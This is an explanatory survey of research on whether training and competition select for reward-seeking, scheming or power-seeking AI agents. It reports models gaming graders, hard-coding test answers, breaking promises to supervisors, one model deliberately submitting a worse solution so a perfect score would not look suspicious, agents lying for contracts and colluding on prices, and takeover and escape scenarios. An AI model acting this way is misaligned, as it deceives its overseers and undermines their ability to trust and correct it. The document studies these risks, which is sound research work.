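An AI that scores well in training may have any of several motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses a behavioural selection model to compare them. It defines a motive as a pattern inside the network that favours actions predicted to bring about a certain result. Good actions earn reward, which strengthens the motives behind those actions. Developers then deploy the trained AI, and its surviving motives influence what happens in the world. A motive might be aimed at any step in this chain.

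| What the AI wants | Why it does well in training | When it might stop behaving well |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current task | Doing the task earns reward | It finds an easier way to get reward, such as changing the score |
| To be deployed | Developers deploy models that do well | Deceiving developers makes its deployment more likely |
| Long-run power | Deployment gives it a chance to gain power | It can gain more by openly disobeying |

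Redwood Research calls AIs that want reward, deployment or something close to these *fitness-seekers*. It calls an AI a *schemer* if it wants something that these can lead to, such as long-run power, and does well in training only as a means to that. A third possibility is an AI with a jumble of narrower motives that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

All of these can score equally well, so selection alone cannot decide between them, just as it could not distinguish the fund that wanted capital from the patient fund that wanted hospitals. The outcome depends on which motives training produces most easily. Wanting reward and wanting power are both simple, since a single goal covers every task. But the schemer, which wants power, also has to reason that earning reward now is the best way to gain power later. During training it always reaches that conclusion, so the reasoning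 never changes what it does. Redwood Research suggests that training may gradually remove such reasoning, leaving a model that just wants reward.

This is a plausible but not strong reason to expect fitness-seekers before schemers. A model that reasons well might need very little thought to conclude that it should behave for now, and nobody knows how quickly training removes a habit that takes so little effort. Redwood Research itself says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

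An AI that wants reward has less use for power than a schemer has, but how much less depends on how far ahead it looks. If it gets its reward after an hour's work, it has almost no chance of taking over a government in that time. If it treats its whole deployment as one long task, its best plan might be to take control of the computers that calculate its reward. The essay also describes AIs that care only about the reward credited to a single action, which should be safer because it is almost impossible to seize power in one action. An AI that wants to be deployed is more worrying, because it would give up reward now to keep its influence later, much as a schemer would.

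### Pleasing the grader

A model that wants reward is hard to identify because it behaves just like a well-intentioned model as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI got round this by changing what models believed about their graders. They generated thousands of fictitious memos, news articles and textbook pages, and trained two copies of a model on different sets. In the first copy's set, the grader preferred a compact way of writing lists in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. In the second copy's set, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy used the compact form more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

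The method depends on the documents describing a conflict between two authorities. In early trials they described the wishes of only one, and models inferred the wishes of the others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required compact lists, inferred that the leaders would want to obey the law, and wrote compact lists.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. One was trained to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leaders, and the method identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for higher scores. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

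They then examined several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that was designed to increase its capabilities and included no safety training. On average across fourteen sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more in later stages. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

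The same thing happened in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had read documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24 per cent if the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap is more informative than the separate rates, because the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, apparently because both sets made it think more about honesty.

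The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a late version of a model that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data, apparently from a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks will score well. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the strength of the trend varied between tasks and the tested versions lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before release. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The results might differ because the models had different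 amounts or kinds of reinforcement learning, but neither experiment shows whether that is the reason.

The experiments also cannot distinguish an AI that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means of gaining influence. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both. They measured a precondition for scheming, since a schemer has to pay attention to its graders, but many models that pay attention to their graders may have no plans beyond the current task.

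### What works everywhere

If the trend in o3 is general, the variety of modern training may help to explain it. Suppose developers have the computing power for 10,000 training exercises. If all the exercises come from one environment, the model can use every one to practise a trick that works only there. If they are spread evenly across a thousand environments, the model can practise a trick specific to one environment only ten times, but it can still practise working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000 exercises.

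Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, formalises this kind of reasoning mathematically. It splits the change in how common a trait is into the contributions of separate training pressures. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in how common it is at the start increases the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

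Money, access and information also help in many environments, so varied training might favour acquiring them for the same reason. This argument would be a better basis for predictions about AI than counting all possible goals, as the theorems on power do, because developers choose the training tasks and anyone with access to the tasks can examine them. But unlike pleasing the grader, which helps in every graded task, collecting resources helps only when useful resources are available and taking them doesn't lower the score.

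Trying to do what people actually want also works in many environments, and reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where graders make mistakes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four games with deliberate loopholes, including one in which the model could tamper with its reward and one in which it evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Outside such games, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely write expected answers directly into their programs to pass tests, and play down problems in their work.

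Cheating of this kind can be fairly sophisticated. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Can developers train power-seeking away?

In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Dario Amodei criticises vague arguments from incentives. He says pessimists imagine an AI that pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. He argues that real models are psychologically more complicated and inherit many humanlike motives from the texts they learn from, but he does not conclude that they are safe.

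This objection succeeds against the claim that training *must* produce power-seekers. Whether a trait spreads depends on its covariance with reward, and developers influence that covariance when they choose tasks and graders. They can also reward good character directly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained at OpenAI on realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education. These situations called for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in fields that the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted when people tried to make them misbehave.

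So reinforcement learning can spread good traits as well as bad ones. But tests of good behaviour don't settle the question Højmark and colleagues raised, because a model that only wanted high marks would also do well on them. Researchers could test whether such training changes a model's motives by giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether graders reward honesty, then checking whether both stay honest.

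Good behaviour does not always carry over to other settings either. In one set of experiments, models that had learned to cheat in training also began to misbehave in other ways. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, they behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave when they worked as agents. This matters for the convergence argument because an agent that works independently for days has far more opportunity to gain power than a chatbot does.

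Three measures helped in those experiments: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The third seems to work because a model that cheats with permission has no reason to learn that it is dishonest. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* proposes that developers extend this idea by labelling exercises that teach skills. The model would learn beforehand that it may have to be ruthless in those exercises, so that it would not make ruthlessness part of its general character.

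These results support Amodei's view that developers can shape a model's motives, but the methods depend on developers noticing when something has gone wrong. To check, they can run what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training inside a sealed system and see whether it gives itself the maximum reward. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes the offer. A schemer would probably decline and wait for a better opportunity.

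If a model fails the test, its developers could train it until it passes, but it might pass because it had learned to distrust such offers, or because the training had replaced its desire for reward with a desire for lasting influence. They could instead change their methods and start again, which takes time, or release the model despite its faults. Redwood Research thinks developers who were not in a race could avoid training against their own tests without exceptional difficulty. In a race, the developer that trains until the warning signs disappear may be the first with a product that looks safe.

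## What has happened when AI agents competed in experiments?

Since 2024, several research groups have studied competition between whole systems by building small worlds in which AI agents compete. Some report that their agents "evolved" to deceive or cooperate.

They use the word for different processes. In some experiments, altered copies of winning agents replace the losers, which is selection on a population. In others, a single agent studies its own results and rewrites its instructions, or researchers retrain it. The convergence argument describes selection on a population, which doesn't require any agent to have winning as a goal. An agent that rewrites its instructions in order to win must already have that goal.

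### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment on a population of agents. Twenty agents competed for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each round, all the agents had to solve the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

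Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the experimenters' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

Pilgrim and colleagues ran three versions of this experiment, ten times each. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another didn't fine errors but charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. The third version was a neutral condition with no money, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

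| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market with fines, an agent that is right with probability *a* earns an average of 100 − 500(1 − *a*) units per round, so it has to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37 per cent, it loses 215 units per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. In the other market, an agent that writes 309 tokens per answer goes bankrupt at about the same time.

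Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts was told how the agents earned money or that they could go bankrupt. The prompts still came to suit their markets. In the market with fines, they included instructions to work step by step and double-check. In the market that charged for tokens, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Accuracy collapsed in that second market even though the market didn't reward wrong answers. This happened because Claude is much better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Biologists call such traits correlated, meaning that they share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model rather than the market. Trait hitchhiking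 in training works similarly, but this experiment involved no training.

Power-seeking could likewise spread or disappear in a market where nobody pays for it, but the arithmetic market doesn't show which traits go together with it.

The neutral condition controls for any bias in the model that rewrites the prompts, such as a tendency to add advice to work carefully. Such a bias would change the prompts even without selection. In the Price equation, this is the term for changes between an individual and its successors. Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs, this could be chance (p = 0.12 after correction for the number of tests), but if it is a real bias, it could account for about half of the rise in the market with fines. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The collapse in accuracy in the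 other market is stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy moved in the opposite direction in the neutral condition.

Selection was also severe there. In eight of the ten runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. But the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round by the end, so the population had probably not finished adapting.

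The experiment leaves out most of what makes competition dangerous. The agents could not trade, communicate or harm one another. They also could not spend their balances, so premise 2 could not operate. Profit kept an agent alive and made it more likely to become a parent, but did not help it earn more. Selection did act on a population, but it acted on accuracy and wordiness, not power-seeking.

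### Lying for a contract

Most studies of more worrying traits have not used a population of agents. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts, such as building an online shop. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based on what the bidders told it. Another copy of GPT-4o, which knew each bidder's real abilities, counted the lies. One bidder then reflected on the session and rewrote its own instructions.

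The experiment tested six models in fifty scenarios. When the instructions did not mention deception, the models won 2 to 10 per cent of contracts before the rewriting and 20 to 48 per cent afterwards. The share of their turns that contained a lie also rose, from 64 to 78 per cent for GPT-5. But even before the rewriting, the models lied at least once in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions.

The client was supposed to pick one of the two bidders, but at the start neither the first nor the second bidder won more than 12 per cent of one-round contests. These odd starting rates make the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

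Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a few honest newcomers could not spread through a population of deceivers. Their experiment cannot show this, because it had no population and each agent rewrote its instructions only once.

The set-up also favours liars. In the published example, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client never finds out what the winner delivers, so a liar never loses a customer, whereas in most real markets at least some buyers complain. Even in this set-up, lying was not the only way to win. In a smaller test, Gemini won every contract after instructions to improve through honesty, though it still lied in about 40 per cent of its turns.

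In this experiment, an agent revised itself, and the trait studied was deception. Lying can help an agent gain power, but Ying and colleagues did not test whether the agents had any goal beyond the contract.

### Winning an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which takes its name from Alexander's essay, El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated readers chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

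The trained models were usually more persuasive, but they were also more often misleading or harmful. These harms rose in eighteen of twenty comparisons, which covered five kinds of harm, two models and two training methods. The most striking increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose by 189 per cent, but only from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. With the same training method, Llama's misrepresentation of products rose by 14 per cent, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of pitches. In the two exceptions, Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

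The gain in persuasiveness also appeared with human readers, not only simulated ones. They preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

It is less clear that success required dishonesty. Qwen misrepresented products about 40 to 57 per cent more often after training, yet its sales hardly improved. El and Zou also compared trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have resembled Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition. Some of the change might therefore come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of which messages readers preferred.

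Selection here acted on messages during the training of a single model, and no population of agents multiplied or died out. The traits observed were deception, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, none of which is power-seeking in itself.

### Two sellers and one adviser

Competitors can also gain at their customers' expense by competing less. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) let two GPT-5.2 agents set prices in simulated markets for thirty periods. Another model then read both agents' records and rewrote the advice they shared. It did this three times.

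The sellers charged more than the competitive price even before receiving advice. The advice did not significantly change their total profit, but it made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to what it would be under monopoly pricing (p = 0.03, one of several comparisons). Sellers were advised to keep a stable discount relative to their rival and to "ratchet" their prices upward when the rival's prices rose, whereas a fiercer competitor would respond to a price rise by undercutting. The sellers kept up this behaviour in four new markets.

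Agents that share an adviser can coordinate much more easily. Two real firms would more likely have separate advisers, each trying to win customers from the other. Tian's experiment is therefore closer to an industry where every firm buys the same pricing software. An outside program revised both agents together, rather than selecting among a population of agents. The outcome gives sellers some power over buyers, but Tian measured prices and profits, not how much the agents sought power.

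### Generous and selfish populations

In an older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), a population of twelve agents played a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, and the recipient gets double the amount given. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. This continued for ten generations.

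Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three of five runs, while societies of GPT-4o agents became slightly less generous in all five. Small differences at the start seemed to matter, since the three Claude societies that became much more generous gave away 50 to 54 per cent in the first generation, and the other two gave away 44 and 47 per cent.

Selection acted on a population in this experiment, but the new agents also knew the goal and revised the survivors' advice to reach it, so the cause of the results is uncertain. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This would make the two societies diverge even if selection had no effect, a possibility Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. They never had the two models compete with each other, and a miserly GPT-4o agent might have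 done very well among generous Claude agents. The trait studied was generosity, so the results are only indirect evidence about power-seeking.

Those models are now old, and more recent studies use different games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. Four models from three companies wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. A program then simulated populations of twelve agents, copying those with higher scores more often, until only one of these three types remained.

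When cooperative, neutral and aggressive strategies started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and neutral strategies narrowly came first in the other two. Aggressive strategies won between 2 and 27 per cent of the time, less than the 33 per cent expected by chance.

Selection mostly did not favour aggression even in another version, where eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and each move had a one-in-ten chance of being reversed by accident. Aggression won 52 to 77 per cent of runs, but a type that makes up two thirds of a population would win 67 per cent by chance. Aggression beat that figure in only three of the twelve combinations.

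Each pair of players in those simulations met for a thousand rounds, which gave them plenty of time to punish betrayal. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied anonymous groups, where nobody can tell who betrayed whom. They simulated 512 people, each of whom picks one of three AI models as an agent and tells it to be selfish or to serve the group. The agents play in groups, and people tend to copy the choices of those who earn more.

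In one of the games, agents contribute to a public good. Every contribution doubles in value, and the group shares the result equally. An agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.5 from its own contribution in a group of four, but about 0.03 in a group of 64. The mix of agents also varies more by chance in small groups, so some consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn a lot and attract imitators.

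After 2,000 generations, 40 per cent of people in groups of four still used cooperative agents, compared with 11 per cent in groups of 64. The large groups achieved 4 per cent of the possible gain from working together, while the small ones achieved 65 per cent. Selfish agents also prevailed in large groups in the other two games, which involved preventing a disaster and sharing a natural resource.

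This is the best experimental support for premise 3 among these studies, since helping the group slowed agents' growth and selection on a population removed most of the helpers. But the simulated agents could not negotiate or build a reputation, and the people copied success without loyalty or scruples. The trait was also selfishness rather than power-seeking, because an agent that keeps its own contribution has not tried to control anybody else's. Premise 2 also requires that winners can use their earnings to grow faster, and here they could not.

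### Measuring power-seeking

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for power-seeking in a simulated community of 25 agents that work in factories and share what they produce. An agent can give resources away or attack others, and it disappears if its resources run out. Zhang and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or weaken one human value at a time, and used another model to search the results for deception and power-seeking.

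Communities in which every agent had a stronger desire for power stayed smaller, while communities with less benevolence quickly collapsed. This suggests that power-seeking can harm a group, but it could still spread within the group, because a power-seeker may outlive its neighbours in a community it has helped to ruin. Testing this would require tracking power-seekers and other agents separately, but the main measure was the size of the whole community. Agents did die out, but selection could not favour some values over others in the main comparison, because researchers had given every agent the same ones.

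Agents may also behave ruthlessly because of their situation. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of actions when agents were under moderate pressure to survive, but disappeared when the agents competed for mates instead. This comparison concerns how circumstances affected aggression, not whether aggressive agents left more descendants. If the same model can be violent in one environment and peaceful in another, an aggressive agent will not necessarily have aggressive offspring.

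*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes another simulation, in which most agents reproduced as soon as they had roughly the minimum energy, while others first built up larger reserves. Premise 1 requires differences like these. But food was abundant and the population grew exponentially, so neither group had to displace the other. Saving energy is also at most a very simple form of power-seeking.

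Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* analysed the network's 1,000 most popular posts and flagged 93 as power-seeking. More than half of the 93 called for changes to the network's rules or structure that would give agents more authority. The flagged posts received about 1.5 times as many upvotes as the others. The 65 agents that wrote them made up half a per cent of all agents but had received 64 per cent of all upvotes.

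That last figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because PropensityLabs searched only the most popular posts, so the authors it found were bound to be popular. Agents that wrote popular posts on any topic would have far more upvotes than the average agent. The same authors received only 12 per cent of comments, and a few posts with inflated vote counts could explain the mismatch with their upvotes.

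The flags are weak evidence too. A single AI model classified the posts, and its criteria for power-seeking included strategies for gaining influence on the site, which popular accounts are likely to discuss anyway. One agent, which calls itself Senator_Tommy, wrote 23 per cent of the flagged posts. An agent that announces a coalition against human oversight may be playing a character, and the analysis did not check whether such agents acquired computing power or money. The data cover only a few days. PropensityLabs looked for signs that agents imitate the power-seeking posts they read, and found none. PropensityLabs tried to measure power-seeking, but its analysis does not show selection acting on a population or agents revising themselves.

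### What would offspring inherit?

Exact copying passes on all of a model's traits but produces no new variants for selection to act on. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore studied tiny models that reproduce with errors. Each model writes out a short program that trains a new model to write out the same program.

In the simplest version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error was fatal. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, to the program. An error in one of these comments did no harm, and all 20 offspring of the altered model inherited it. In further experiments on populations, selection improved such models, so they can evolve in Lewontin's sense. Selection acted on the ability to reproduce, not on power-seeking.

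Selection also reduced the number of errors. An AI that learned to copy itself perfectly would satisfy premise 4 but stop producing the variation that premise 1 needs. Reproduction by teaching a new model is still impractical for large models, since even a small one takes billions of tokens and days of computing. Reproduction through prompts is more likely for now, and the arithmetic market showed how much prompts can change behaviour.

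### An experiment on five premises

To test the argument, researchers would need a population of agents that can reinvest what they win and pass on their dispositions, and a way to measure power-seeking. They would also need to measure whether each premise holds, rather than assume it, and then remove that condition to see whether the outcome changes. Giving power-seekers faster growth and letting them multiply would not be an adequate test, because the result already follows from the replicator equation.

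For example, a hundred agents could run small businesses in a sealed simulation for a hundred rounds. Customers would choose freely between them and return to those that served them well. Each agent would decide how much of its income to spend on growth, such as better tools or more computing time, and how much on some other aim its owner had. Agents could also buy up suppliers, mislead rivals or try to change the market's rules, but none would be given instructions about power. The most successful agents would be copied with alterations, and bankrupt ones would be removed.

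Researchers would have to measure power-seeking separately from success. If they counted every agent that became rich as a power-seeker, power-seekers would win by definition. They could test a copy of each new agent before the agent started trading, for example by checking whether the copy gives up access it no longer needs or accepts a budget limit that it could evade. They would then delete the copy so that the test could not affect the business.

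| Premise | What to measure | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents differ in power-seeking | The spread of test scores | Start with identical agents and copy them exactly |
| 2. Power can be reinvested | Whether richer agents grow faster afterwards | Reset all balances after each round |
| 3. Other aims cost growth | Whether agents that spend on them fall behind | Pay for those aims from outside the agents' income |
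| 4. Successors inherit the disposition | How similar the scores of parents and offspring are | Give new agents prompts from the original pool |
| 5. Nothing restrains the winners | Whether rivals, customers or rules slow them down | Add an inspector whose fines exceed their advantage |

Breeders have a formula for combining some of these measurements:

R = h²S.

S is the average score of the next generation's parents on the tests for power-seeking, minus the average for the whole population. h² is the fraction of this difference that their offspring keep, and R is the resulting change in the average score from one generation to the next. If the parents score ten points above average and the offspring keep 60% of that, the average rises by six points. If S is negative, the market favours agents that seek less power.

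The experiment would have seven versions: one with all five premises switched on, five with a different premise switched off in each, and a neutral condition. Running each version ten times would require 700,000 agent-rounds (one agent acting in one round), about 47 times as many as Pilgrim and colleagues used. That is large but not unrealistic, although the result would apply outside the simulation only if the simulated customers behaved enough like real ones.

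If the argument is right about this market, power-seeking should spread when all five premises hold, and much less or not at all when one is missing. If it spread just as quickly when researchers reset the balances every round, compounding power could not be the cause, and a correlation between power-seeking and competence would be a better explanation. If power-seekers lost customers and shrank even without an inspector, the market itself would be restraining them.

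The same experiment could help distinguish agents that want power for its own sake from those that are saving it to use later. Near the end, researchers could truthfully tell some of the surviving agents that the competition will stop in ten rounds and that capital will then be worthless. An agent that had been saving for hospitals should start building them, while one that wanted only capital would have no reason to stop accumulating it.

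## Would many competing AIs keep one another in check?

Suppose ten AI systems of similar strength trade with one another, and one starts stealing computing time from the rest. The other nine can refuse to deal with it, shut it out of their networks or attack it, and it may end up poorer than if it had stayed honest. Premise 5, that nothing effective restrains the winners, fails here because their rivals restrain them. Premise 3 may also fail, because grabbing power slows the thief's growth.

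In the experiments, cooperative strategies mostly won when agents met the same partner for a thousand rounds, while selfish agents did best in large anonymous groups. The theory of repeated games explains the difference.

### When honesty pays

Suppose two AI systems can each spend 1 unit to give the other 3, for example by passing on a warning about a security flaw. If both help, each gains 2. If only one helps, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither helps, neither gains or loses anything. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round each AI does better by refusing.

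Now suppose that after every round there is a probability w of another, and that each AI helps until the other refuses, then never helps it again. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so two AIs that always help can each expect 2/(1 − w). An AI that refuses in the first round gets 3 then and nothing afterwards. Always helping brings 20 if w is 0.9 but only 2.5 if w is 0.2, and it is better than refusing at the start whenever w is above 1/3.

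More generally, let T be the payoff for betraying a partner who helps, R the payoff when both help and P the payoff when neither does. Cooperation is stable if

w > (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from betrayal, and the bottom is how far the traitor's payoff drops once its partner retaliates. Here the fraction is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or 1/3. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the biologist Martin Nowak writes the condition as w > c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the partner.

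Mistakes make cooperation harder. Nowak recounts that tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, won two computer tournaments, but that one accidental refusal can set off a long series of reprisals. A more generous version forgives a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, where c is what a player gives up by helping and b is what the partner gains. In this example c is 1 and b is 3, so the probability is 2/3. If the game is almost sure to continue, a player who refuses saves 1 but has a one-in-three chance of losing 3, an average loss of 1, so forgiving any more often would make refusal profitable.

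An AI that cooperates for these reasons doesn't have to care about its partner. It may want only power and have worked out that betrayal would bring it less. So although repeated dealing makes premise 3 false when applied to honesty, the AIs that survive could still all be power-seekers.

The model also assumes that the victim will survive to retaliate. Suppose instead that one AI can attack the other and take everything it owns. Peace gives each of them 2 per round. War destroys a fifth of their combined income, so the winner gets 3.2 in every later round and the loser gets nothing. An attack then pays if the chance of victory is above 2/3.2, or 62.5 per cent. The probability of another round doesn't affect this threshold, because the winner enjoys its gains for as long as peace would have lasted. Frequent dealings therefore don't discourage a decisive attack in the way they discourage petty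 cheating.

### Reputation among strangers

Many AIs will deal with partners they never meet again. Nowak's condition for cooperation in such cases is q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. People learn each other's reputations through gossip, but AIs could share complete records of every transaction, so q might be much higher for them.

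Reputation works only if punishing a cheat does not look like cheating. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated the evolution of rules for judging others and found that selection led to a simple one. Anyone who helps a party in good standing or refuses to help one in bad standing gains a good reputation, and anyone who does the reverse gains a bad one. Under this rule, an AI that refused to trade with a thief would improve its own reputation.

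Nowak gives three further conditions, which concern relatives, neighbours and rival groups.

| Why an AI might help | Nowak's condition | Between AIs | Between AIs and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other is a relative | r > c/b, where r is relatedness | Easy for copies of one model | They are not relatives |
| They will meet again | w > c/b | Likely if they trade often | Only while people can return help or withhold it |
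| Others will hear of it | q > c/b | Likely if they share records | Only if other AIs mind how an AI treats people |
| They are neighbours in a network | b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours | Hard if each AI has thousands of partners | Possible in small, closed communities |
| Their group competes with others | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | Easier with many small groups | Only if groups that include people do better |

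Cooperation between related AIs can help, but a thousand copies of one model might cooperate so well that they acted as a single competitor. Counting AI systems can therefore greatly exaggerate how many independent rivals could restrain a power-seeker.

### Coalitions against the strongest

Weaker AIs can also combine against a stronger one, as states have often done. If three AIs hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent of all power, the first can defeat either of the others alone but not both together. Each of the weaker two has good reason to defend the other, because it would otherwise face a rival with 70 per cent.

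Competing AIs can't keep one another in check once one of them holds more than half of their combined resources. If the strongest AI starts with 40 per cent and grows one percentage point a year faster than the others, it reaches half in about 41 years. If it grows ten points faster, it takes about four. The others have to notice in time and agree to act, although each would prefer to leave the fighting to someone else.

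A successful coalition makes premise 5 false for any single AI that tries to dominate. It does much less to protect AIs that aren't interested in power. Members must stay strong to be useful allies, and one that gave half its income to hospitals would soon be a burden. So power-seekers as a class could still dominate, even if they kept one another in check indefinitely.

A balance of power among strong agents also doesn't necessarily protect weaker ones. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance between them partly by dividing up Poland, which had ceased to exist as a state by 1795.

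### Trade and law

Trade gives an AI another reason to leave its rivals alone. Suppose each AI earns 2 units in peace, including half a unit from trading with the other. Without that trade, the two AIs' earnings would total 3 units, and war would destroy a fifth of this, leaving the victor with 2.4. An attacker would then need an 83 per cent chance of victory for war to be worthwhile. But if it could copy its victim's skills, as software often can, it would keep the gains from trade, and the required chance would fall back to 62.5 per cent.

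In *44* (Filan, 2025), an episode of a podcast about risks from AI, the law professor Peter Salib applies this reasoning to AIs and people. A company currently owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it if the AI's goals differ from the company's. An AI with different goals has a reason to escape, and people have a reason to strike first. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue.

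Salib relies on ordinary contracts to keep the peace between people and AIs, such as one in which people provide computing time and an AI finds a cure for a kind of cancer. Courts can enforce these contracts, and each one leaves both sides better off. A treaty in which each side promises not to destroy the other would be useless, because no court would survive a breach to enforce it. The two sides can trade every day but go to war only once, so the more days they expect to trade, the more valuable peace becomes.

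Filan suggested that reputation could serve the same purpose without courts. Salib replied that economies based on reputation alone tend to be small and close-knit, and that strangers need law for large transactions. Salib also accepts that the whole argument fails for an AI so strong that it has nothing to fear from people, unless trading with them is worth more to it than what it could take from them.

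Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should worry less about whether AIs share human values. Someone choosing a country to move to would want good prices, people with useful skills and little crime, and would be unlikely to check a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should want much the same from AIs, because what AIs want matters little if they get it by trading under a law that everyone accepts.

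A reader replied that the law must also stop anybody from seizing central power, and thought that many competing AIs might prevent this. If so, law depends on the balance of power and does not replace it, because a court order would have little effect on an AI that can defeat everyone willing to enforce it.

### Systems that do one job

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third check those designs for faults. Together they could do everything a single superintelligent agent could, including the research that produces better AI. Developers could make it hard for the systems to collude by training them differently and giving them different information.

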